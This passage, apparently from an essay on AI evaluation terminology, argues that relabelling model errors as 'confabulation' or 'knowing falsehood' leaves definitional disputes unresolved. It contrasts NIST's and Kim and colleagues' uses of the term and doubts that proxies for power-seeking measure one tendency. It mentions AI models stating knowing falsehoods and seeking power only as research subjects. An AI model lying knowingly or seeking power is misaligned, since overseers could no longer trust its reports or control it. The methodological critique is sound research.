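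A new word may also be no clearer than the old one. NIST uses "confabulation" for all confident falsehoods and for outputs that contradict the prompt or earlier statements, while Kim and colleagues use it for one subtype. Two reports on "confabulation" could therefore measure different things, as reports on "hallucination" already could. Even with the term "knowing falsehood", researchers must still decide what a model knows. Renaming the proxies for power-seeking would likewise not show that they measure a common tendency.
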